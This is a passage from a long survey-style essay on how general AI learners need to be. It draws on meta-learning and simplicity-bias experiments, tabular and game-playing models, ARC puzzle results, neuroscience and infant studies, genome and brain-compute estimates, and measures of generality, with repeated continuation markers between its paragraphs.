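| Transformer | 74 | 62 | 19 | 15 |

The learner with built-in symmetries scored best on all four. It treats all pixels alike and all labels alike, which suits tasks made by scrambling both. The Transformer lacked these symmetries and had to learn a similar method from thousands of examples. The broader design was therefore a few points less accurate here and needed much more training, but it didn't require the engineer to know the right symmetry.

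The LSTM probably scored poorly because its memory is small. Across several designs, the amount of information a network could carry from one example to the next predicted its performance better than its number of weights did.

More variety also made training harder. The networks made almost no progress for a long period, about 35,000 steps in one case, and this delay grew with the number of tasks. Some runs were still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues removed the delay by keeping the same order of labels in part of each training batch. The network first memorised this easier part and then learned the general method.

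A learner can gain knowledge of a subject without becoming narrower. When a network already trained on ordinary photographs processed the images first, the Transformer's score on new photographs rose from 19% to about 45%, and it could still learn the other kinds of image. The breadth in these experiments is still small, because every training task came from one set of digits and had ten labels.

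Allan Raventós and colleagues found the same change in a simpler problem, fitting lines to noisy data, in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023). They varied the number of tasks used to train Transformers. A network trained on too few tasks behaved as though those were the only ones possible. Once the number of tasks passed a threshold, the network came close to the best method for all tasks of that type, including tasks absent from its training.

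### A preference for simple functions

Delétang and Kirsch's experiments changed what learners could do or what they had seen. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead kept the set of functions the learner could represent fixed and changed only how strongly it preferred simple ones. The target functions took seven bits and returned one, so there were 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3\times10^{38}$. The network had ten layers of 40 units and could express all of these functions. Mingard and colleagues roughly measured a function's complexity by compressing its list of 128 outputs and taking the length of the result.

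They first asked which functions a network computes before any training. With small random weights, the chance of getting a particular function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two effects cancel:

$$\text{(number of functions)}\times\text{(chance of each)}\approx2^{K}\times2^{-K}=1.$$

As groups, simple and complex functions were therefore about equally likely. Larger random weights weakened the preference for simple functions. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as an average one, but this was not enough.

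A made-up example shows why such a strong preference for simple functions can fail. Suppose the chance of each function falls as $2^{-0.8K}$ instead. A function of complexity 20 is then $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) times as likely as one of complexity 120. But there are $2^{100}$ times as many functions of complexity 120, so as a group they are about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20. A learner picking among functions that fit its data will nearly always find a complicated one.

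In the main test, the networks learned 64 of the 128 outputs perfectly and then predicted the rest. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. The network with the stronger preference made far fewer errors than the other on simple targets, but the difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex ones.

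Mingard and colleagues also limited breadth directly by excluding every function above a certain complexity. If the limit was below the target's complexity, the learner usually couldn't fit the data. A limit exactly at the target's complexity gave the fewest errors. Raising it further made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the network with a strong bias toward simple functions. That network could therefore keep almost the whole range of functions while needing little extra data. A narrower class would have been slightly better, but only if someone already knew the target's complexity.

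These experiments need little computation. Drawing 100 million random networks and running each on all 128 inputs takes about $4\times10^{14}$ operations, which one of the processors in the budget example could do in less than a second. The experiments are also far from real tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), includes tests on digits and small photographs. Larger initial weights again led to more errors, and the advantage of networks with a stronger preference for simple functions shrank when a quarter or half of the labels were wrong. The larger weights might have harmed training in other ways too, but in the seven-bit experiments the measured preference predicted quite well which functions the trained networks found. Mingard and colleagues expect that large language models rely on many other biases, and they don't claim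 that simplicity explains everything.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a bias designed for one kind of data can help with another. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one column per pixel, and trained convolutional networks on the result. These networks assume that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is false for such images. They performed well anyway. Goldblum and colleagues trace this to simplicity, using a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

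$$\text{error on new data}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$K$ is the length in bits of the compressed network and $n$ is the number of training examples. If a network compresses to 8,000 bits and learns from 100,000 examples, its error on new data is at most 17 percentage points above its training error, with 99% confidence. If it compresses only to a million bits, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and is uninformative. For the networks trained on tables, the bound came close to the actual error.

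They also measured the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to number sequences generated by formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from $(2+i)\times i$. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and this bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-3 could have learned the bias from its training text, but untrained versions of the smaller GPT-2, with random weights, also gave higher probabilities to repetitive sequences.

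Another test combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on a large dataset. The combined learner relied more on the large network only where this improved the fit enough to outweigh a penalty. It did well on both kinds of dataset, which removed the need to choose a network in advance but required training and running both. This result agrees with the earlier calculation about mixing a narrow class of hypotheses with a wide one.

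### One general method against tuned specialists

For two decades, the best predictions from tables of data came from methods that build many decision trees. Engineers tune these methods separately for each table. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) replaced the tuning with a Transformer called TabPFN, which is similar to Kirsch and colleagues' learner but much larger. It trained on about 100 million artificial tables, each generated by passing random numbers through a random network of causes and effects. Given a real table, it reads all the labelled rows at once and predicts the missing labels by in-context learning.

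Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with tree methods, support vector machines and other methods on 57 real datasets of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores so that the best result on each dataset counts as 1 and the worst as 0. After up to four hours of tuning for each method, TabPFN averaged 0.952 on classification, against 0.822 for CatBoost, the strongest tree method. For predicting numbers, the averages were 0.968 and 0.875. CatBoost still won on some datasets. Without tuning, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per classification dataset to beat a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours.

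Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, or 2,688 card-hours. If an hour on one card costs as much as an hour on the eight-core machine used to tune the older methods, training TabPFN costs as much as tuning them for 672 tables, and the general method is cheaper for any larger number. Even if each card performed $10^{14}$ operations a second, training would take about $10^{21}$ operations, a millionth of the feasible budget.

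TabPFN used a graphics card for its predictions, though the other methods would not have gained from one. Its designers also chose what the artificial tables it was trained on looked like, including their missing values and irrelevant columns, which means people supplied much of its knowledge about tables. The result may not extend to every field, since *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no advantage for tabular foundation models on medical data.

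In control tasks, algorithms that learn from reward have usually needed new settings for each type of problem. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; revised version in *Nature*, 2025) describes Dreamer, an algorithm that uses the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from video games to simulated robots. Dreamer learns a world model from experience and improves its behavior on futures that the model predicts. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples, which takes a long series of steps, such as making an iron pickaxe.

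Dreamer's algorithm learned a wide range of tasks, but it trained a separate network from random weights for each one. Each trained network was therefore competent at only one task, and nothing learned in one game helped with the next. For Minecraft, Dreamer trained for 100 million steps in a version of the game where blocks break faster than usual. At 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of continuous play, while an experienced player can find a diamond within an hour. Each agent needed only one graphics processor, so the computation was modest. The engineers avoided the work of tuning, but Dreamer still needed far more experience than a human-level learner would have to learn from.

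*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares o1-ioi, a model trained specially for programming contests, with o3, a later general model. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with a hand-made procedure that generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped similar ones, and chose which to submit. Under the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, the system scored 213 points, when a gold medal required roughly 360. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362. On the same problems, o3 scored 396 under the limit of 50. It generated about 1,000 solutions per problem and needed no contest procedure. It often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one, a method that nobody had built in.

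This is weaker evidence for breadth than it seems. o3 was also a newer model with more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI credits that training and more computation per problem. A fair test would also have given o3 the hand-made procedure. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, using gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. They generated many solutions, grouped and ranked them, and submitted from each group in turn. The system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. So a specialised procedure can still make up for a weaker model, though it takes many more attempts, and a stronger general model may no longer need it.

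### Very small specialists

The best case for narrow learners comes from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles based on Chollet's ideas about measuring intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) presents a network for such puzzles that has seven million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model.

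The network starts with a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it revises the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the notes themselves, and then uses the notes to revise the answer. Because it reuses the same small set of weights at every step, it can perform a long computation without having many weights to overfit. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the network solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in ARC-AGI-2.

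Training took about three days on four processors. If each performed $10^{15}$ operations a second, that is about $10^{21}$ operations, roughly the same as for TabPFN. The resulting network solves only one type of puzzle. The same design also does well on hard sudokus and mazes when trained separately on each, but none of the trained networks can hold a conversation or add a list of numbers.

Even on ARC puzzles, the network learns differently from a person. Its training includes the example pairs from the test puzzles, and each puzzle has its own identifying code. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that accuracy fell to zero without the right code. The network therefore needs more training for each new puzzle, because once trained it can't infer a rule from the examples alone. The same paper found that about 11 percentage points of the score came from solving 1,000 altered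 versions of each puzzle and taking a vote among the answers.

General models have since done much better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per puzzle, and the ARC Prize Foundation reports 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). On ARC-AGI-2, Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' training may have included many similar puzzles, so the scores don't measure how well they handle something entirely new. But the models take a puzzle's examples as input, and they can do many other tasks.

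Training a general model with $10^{27}$ operations takes as much compute as a million training runs of $10^{21}$ operations each. Someone who wanted only a fair score on ARC-AGI-1, or good predictions from small tables, would have no reason to train the general model. If an adult's work consisted of a few thousand separate tasks, each with a clear format and plenty of examples, training a small network for each would also take far less compute than training one general model.

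Few human tasks come in that form. A new employee may get one demonstration and a list of exceptions, and has to fill in the rest from what they already know about language, people and machines. A separate network for this job would have to learn that background knowledge from the job's own data, or get it from a broader learner that already had it.

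## Evidence from human and animal minds

People acquire their background knowledge with a brain that uses about 20 watts. An educated adult is the only agreed example of human-level learning with limited resources. Researchers disagree about how general human learning is, how much of their ability people inherit, and how much computation their brains perform.

### How general people are

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's design could in theory learn anything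 computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make the opposing case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution adapted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

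Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but is weak compared with the best programs. LeCun explains that good play requires searching a large tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory for it. That limits human competence, but it is weaker evidence about human learning. AlphaZero played about 44 million games in training, while someone who played 20 games a day for 20 years would play 146,000. People learn much more from each game, though they also have books and coaches. A human-level learner, as defined here, may also be as bad at chess as most adults.

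Hassabis answered that it is amazing people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. But chess took centuries to reach its modern form and no single person could design a 747, so people achieved these things by pooling their knowledge. His better evidence is that one person can learn to play chess well or fly an airliner, although none of our ancestors needed either skill to survive.

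The comparison with a Turing machine is correct but doesn't show much. With paper, a pencil and instructions, a person can carry out any program, but very slowly. At one chess position a minute, without sleep, a person would need 19 years to evaluate ten million positions, which a good program can examine in seconds. Hassabis's argument therefore shows that people can represent a wide range of things, as genetic programming also can, but the dispute is about what people can learn in a lifetime.

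Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. LeCun has illustrated this with the million fibres of the optic nerve. If each fibre is either on or off, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs and $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort them into two classes. A brain that stores $10^{15}$ bits can represent at most $2^{10^{15}}$ of these. However, a computer built from every atom in the observable universe could also represent almost none of them. No physical learner can be universal in this sense, so the calculation doesn't show that people are more specialised than another learner could be. Nearly all of these ways of sorting inputs are also patternless and would be useless to anyone.

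Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from finite energy. A system that spreads its energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each one, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. This assumes that the first system divides its energy equally, but it could give half to one task, a quarter to another and so on, much as Solomonoff induction weights programs. The argument also assumes that learning one task doesn't reduce the energy needed to learn another. Suppose 1,000 tasks take 100 hours each to learn, and 90 of those hours go to learning background knowledge that all the tasks share. Learning the tasks separately takes 100,000 hours, but a learner that acquires the background knowledge once needs only 10,090.

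Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but warn of "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a network worse at another. They doubt that a system for folding both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. They are probably right, because the two tasks have little in common. Law, medicine and teaching have much more in common, because all three depend on language and an understanding of people.

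They propose replacing the goal of human-level generality with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, and leave the exact meaning of "useful" open. To speed up learning, they favour world models and self-supervised learning, which trains a network to predict one part of its data from another.

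SAI emphasises specialisation but still requires a range of learning at least as wide as a person's, though one system doesn't need to have all the skills at once. Much of the dispute with Hassabis is therefore about the word "general" and about range of competence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, without treating it as a single capacity. By that definition, people can have general intelligence without being able to achieve every goal in every environment.

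### One learning method or many specialised parts

People learn many subjects that evolution can't have prepared them for, which suggests that the brain has a broadly applicable way of learning. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) goes further, proposing that people learn all significant mental skills and that the genome supplies only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised the rival view that the mind consists largely of inherited programs for particular problems, such as recognising faces or avoiding predators.

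Cannell's most striking evidence comes from newborn ferrets. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from their eyes to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to light. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that groups of cells there responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as in normal visual cortex. The connections between cells also came to resemble those of visual cortex, although the surgeons had not touched them.

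Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested what ferrets perceive when visual input is routed to the auditory pathway. They rewired only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how the ferrets learned to go left for a light on the normal side and right for a sound. When a light then appeared on the rewired side, they went left. The ferrets could still detect this light after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, but not after the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed as well.

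*Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) add that the animals only had to detect a light, so nobody has shown that they used the new cells that respond to angles. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the auditory cortex applied an operation it already had to a new input. In their view, no area of the cortex can take on an arbitrary function, even in early development.

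Makin and Krakauer also describe an experiment on mice in which a stroke had destroyed the patch of cortex for one whisker. Neighbouring cells did not switch to that whisker. Cells that already responded to it began to respond more strongly, but only after researchers had plucked the other whiskers and the mice had to rely on that one.

This criticism weakens the idea that cortex can learn anything more than it weakens the idea of a common learning method. Makin and Krakauer themselves think that the auditory and visual areas have a similar basic architecture. Anna Roe, who worked on the early rewiring experiments, says in *On curiosity, neuroscience, and building interdisciplinary bridges* that they led her to think of columns of cortical cells as "ubiquitous and adaptable". A method that works for both sight and sound is much broader than a support vector machine with a fixed kernel. But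 sights and sounds both have regular structure in space or time, and the experiments don't show that the same tissue could learn algebra.

Cannell argues that failures to learn don't refute his thesis, just as an old processor is still a universal computer even if some calculations would take it longer than a human lifetime. By that standard, almost no experiment could count against his thesis. The standard also disregards what a learner can't learn in a lifetime, which is what matters when computation is limited.

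Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argues that intelligence is a system of interdependent, specialised parts, each with a particular internal job, much as the heart's job is to supply the body with oxygen. He calls neural networks and evolutionary search "generically intelligent" because they can be trained on any problem that allows gradual improvement with the available computing power. But he writes that "genericity is not the same as generality", and denies that such a method amounts to a mind.

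In Yudkowsky's account, evolution couldn't work toward general intelligence, because every addition had to be useful immediately. It built complex systems for other purposes until the accumulated parts happened to be sufficient for it. A human designer can plan several parts together and doesn't have to repeat this history. Yudkowsky still expected even a primitive general AI to need a great deal of built-in complexity. Since then, networks trained by one simple procedure have learned thousands of tasks, which is evidence against needing to design each part by hand.

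Specialised areas in an adult brain need not be inherited. Readers of different scripts recognise words with nearly the same small area of the visual cortex, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for that area to have evolved for reading. The evidence on faces is mixed. Michael Arcaro and colleagues found in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face areas. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues reported that people blind from birth do have face-selective responses in the usual place when they touch models of faces. Perhaps inherited connections favour a location for face recognition, and experience by sight or touch develops the skill there.

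### What infants start with

Infants seem to be born with some expectations about the world. In *Core Knowledge* (2007), Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler propose four inherited systems, which deal with objects, agents, number and space, and perhaps a fifth for social partners. The object system, for example, leads infants to expect things to hold together, move along continuous paths and influence each other only on contact.

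Some of this knowledge appears before infants have had time to learn much. In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers* (2009), Véronique Izard and colleagues played sequences of 4 or 12 syllables to babies at most a few days old and showed them pictures of 4 or 12 shapes. The babies looked longer when the numbers matched. Other results have been harder to replicate. Infants had seemed to prefer a puppet that helped another over one that hindered it, but when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment together, about half of the infants chose each puppet.

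Infants a few months old have had time to learn from experience, and experiments with neural networks show that experience alone can teach some of what these infants know. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict missing parts of videos in terms of learned features rather than pixels. They then showed the networks pairs of events, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The networks' prediction errors were usually larger for the impossible event. Even networks trained on a week of video did better than chance. A learner can therefore acquire such expectations without inheriting them, though these results don't show that infants acquire them this way.

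Newly hatched chicks allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can control everything they see. Lalit Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, studied chicks raised in a chamber where they saw only one object. The chicks could later recognise it from new angles. Pandey and colleagues simulated the view from inside the chamber and trained Transformers on the simulated images, using a rule that treats images close together in time as similar. The Transformers also learned to recognise the object from new angles. For this task at least, a fairly general network needed no more visual experience than an animal with an evolved brain.

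Animals also inherit skills much more specific than expectations about objects. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth, before it could have learned much by trial and error. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that an animal's learning mainly adjusts this wiring. He regards evolution as the slower learning process that produced it.

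### The limit set by the genome

The human genome's six billion bits, two for each of its letters, come to 750 megabytes for the whole body. Zador compares this with the brain's roughly $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ connections. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take

$$10^{14}\times37=3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has no such problem. Its 302 neurons have around 7,000 connections, which take some 60,000 bits to list, and its genome holds 200 million.

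The human genome must therefore describe the brain with rules that apply to many cells at once. Cannell makes the same point about the primary visual cortex, which has some 200 million neurons but may need no more genetic code than a much smaller area. He concludes that learning must supply most of the detail. Zador concludes instead that evolution has to compress innate behaviour into general wiring rules, which may themselves help an animal learn.

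The limit on size is compatible with both conclusions. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the human genome, which would be 60 megabytes. Even if the brain's share were a tenth of that, six megabytes could hold a lot of specialised rules. Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested the compression idea in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* by using a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. This made the description of the larger network's weights orders of magnitude shorter than a full list. Before any training of its own, the larger network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one. On harder problems, the compressed starting point also made it easier to learn new tasks.

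The human genome's six billion bits set an upper limit on how much information a human-like learning machine has to start with, apart from what the machinery of the egg cell contributes. That is small compared with the files of a large language model, but far too much to find by blind search, since Levin search reaches only about 62 bits on the feasible budget. An engineer who needs even a few thousand bits of inherited bias has to find them with a method that exploits partial progress, or copy them from biology.

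### Learning from a child's data

Experiments with child-sized data test how much a learner with little built in can learn from the input a child receives. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, covering about 1% of the child's waking hours. Their network learned to match video frames with what people were saying at the time, using 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

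In the test, the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball" or "crib". It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a larger network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%. When the pictures showed unfamiliar examples on plain white backgrounds, the child's-eye network scored only 35%. It could therefore learn some word meanings from ordinary associations, but most of what it learned depended on the scenes it had seen. It also received written transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound.

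A child hears perhaps two to seven million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 12. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as many.

In the 2024 round, the best of 31 entries was GPT-BERT, which learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. On a test of grammar, it picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time, close to the 89% at which individual people agree with the intended answers. On a test of basic world knowledge it scored about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. Grammar can therefore be learned from as many words as a child encounters, without much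 built-in knowledge of language, but these models learned little about the world.

Entries that used more computation generally did better, but the 2025 rules limited training to ten passes over the data. A network with 100 million weights needs roughly $10^{18}$ operations for ten passes, a billionth of the feasible budget, so these results are weak evidence of what much more computation could achieve. Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) examined that possibility in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*. Training on 200 million tokens of text, they combined larger networks, stronger penalties on large weights and averaging over several networks. They estimate that in the limit this matches a standard method trained on about five times as much data, which is a useful gain but tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

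Counting words may understate how much a child receives. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. If each of the two million fibres from the eyes carries about one byte a second, that comes to

$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times2{,}000{,}000\approx10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

about as much data as the text that trains a large language model. But much of it is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak well. The estimate therefore doesn't explain how people learn language from so few words. Part of the explanation may be that children choose what to look at, ask questions and see the results of their own actions, none of which a recording can provide.

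### The computation in a human life

Joseph Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how fast a computer must be to do what the brain does, given the right software. One of his methods counts the signals that arrive at synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each receives on average one signal every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must perform $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ a second is enough.

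Thirty years last about $10^9$ seconds, which gives these totals:

| Operations per second | Operations over 30 years | Compared with a budget of $10^{27}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | One hundred-thousandth |
| $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ | One thousandth |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | One tenth |
| $10^{21}$ | $10^{30}$ | A thousand times as much |

The last row is an extreme case. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so at body temperature 20 watts can erase at most about $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than $10^{21}$ operations a second.

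On the central estimate, an adult's lifetime of learning uses about a thousandth of the feasible computation budget. This is good evidence that human-level learning doesn't inherently require more computation than people can afford. But Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create. A less suitable learning method could need far more than a thousand times as much computation as the brain.

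These totals leave out the evolution of the brain, because a newborn inherits the results of evolution in its genome without repeating the search, and a human-level machine may have equivalent assumptions built in. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on forecasting advanced AI estimates that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed about $10^{41}$ operations, which is $10^{14}$ times the feasible budget.

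Even the last part of that history would take too much computation to repeat. Human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, or 240,000 generations of 25 years. Assuming 10,000 adults per generation, that makes 2.4 billion lives. At $10^{24}$ operations each, they total about $2\times10^{33}$ operations, two million times the budget.

An engineer probably wouldn't need to repeat as much computation as evolution used. Most of that computation kept animals alive, and whether an animal had offspring gave natural selection little information about its genes. Engineers can also study brains, design networks deliberately and train them on text written by people who already had human biases. However, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how likely it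 was to evolve. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore weak evidence that it would usually produce intelligence.

### What separates people from other apes

Chimpanzees share most of their genes with humans and have similarly structured brains, but no chimpanzee has learned what an educated human adult knows. The difference might come from the learning method, the size of the brain or the culture around the learner.

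A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's. Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that this is about the number expected for a primate brain of its size, which fits the view that evolution mostly enlarged an existing learner. But size alone can't be sufficient, because long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice as many as humans.

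For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing hand, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes about a third of the time. The experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. But the results suggest that young children are better than apes at learning from others before they are much better at solving physical problems alone.

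Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten found a related difference in 2005. They showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, so the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees skipped them but the children still copied them. Copying every step is wasteful with a simple box, but it is a good strategy for learning a recipe or a craft, where a beginner often can't tell which steps matter.

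Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) collects cases of people with normal brains who lacked the local culture. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people lived on local plants and animals. They starved while eating nardoo, a fern whose spore cases are poisonous unless properly prepared. Their ability to learn did little to help them in the time they had, because they lacked the knowledge that earlier generations had built up.

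Culture isn't sufficient either. In the 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua kept up with the boy in many ways and responded to spoken phrases, but never learned to speak. Chimpanzees' limited vocal control partly explains this, but later apes that learned signs or symbols didn't acquire anything like adult language either. By contrast, deaf children in Nicaragua began to develop a new sign language when schools brought them together from the late 1970s, although nobody had taught them one.

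The evidence best supports explaining human intelligence by a combination of a larger brain of the usual primate kind, a stronger tendency to learn from other people, and a culture worth learning from. None of it shows that people needed a wholly new learning method. A machine that learns from books also has access to what earlier generations worked out. Educated adults have the same help, so comparisons between them and the machine should allow it.

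## How general today's leading AI systems are

Large language models are trained on far more text than any educated adult has read and can answer questions about most of it, but that alone doesn't make them general. To judge their generality, we need a measure that doesn't rise just because a system gets better at something.

### Measuring generality separately from ability

The variance of a system's scores across tasks is a poor measure of its generality, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*. An agent that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 on four tasks would count as less general than one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, because doubling every score raises the variance. If an agent can only pass or fail each task, the variance is $R(1-R)$, where $R$ is its average score, so the variance adds no information beyond the average. An agent that fails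 every task has zero variance, so it would count as perfectly general.

Hernández-Orallo later worked with others on a measure that takes the difficulty of each task into account. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that an agent solves. Its capability $\Psi$ and its spread $S$ are

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty\psi(h)\,dh,\qquad S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2},$$

and its generality is $1/S$. Suppose difficulties run evenly from 0 to 10 and three agents each solve half of the tasks, so that all three have a capability of 5. The first solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it. Its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. The second solves half of the tasks at every level, which gives a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. The third solves only the harder half, like a chess program that beats grandmasters and can't add. Its generality is 0.14.

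This measure can reveal narrow skill that an average hides. In one test, solvers had to find the next letter in a series, with difficulty measured by Levin's $Kt$. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some hard series but missed easier ones with a different kind of pattern. They were less general than most of the 48 people who took the test.

Applying the measure to language models would require a single scale of difficulty covering law, vision and chess, and nobody has an agreed one. Researchers therefore tend to borrow a different method from psychology. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor, $g$. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities,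 not to the number of abilities.

Language models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of scores that explain most of the differences between models. The first sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half of the variance. The second is barely distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weight to carrying out tasks on a computer and negative weight to vision and the hardest mathematics. Several of Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scores lowest.

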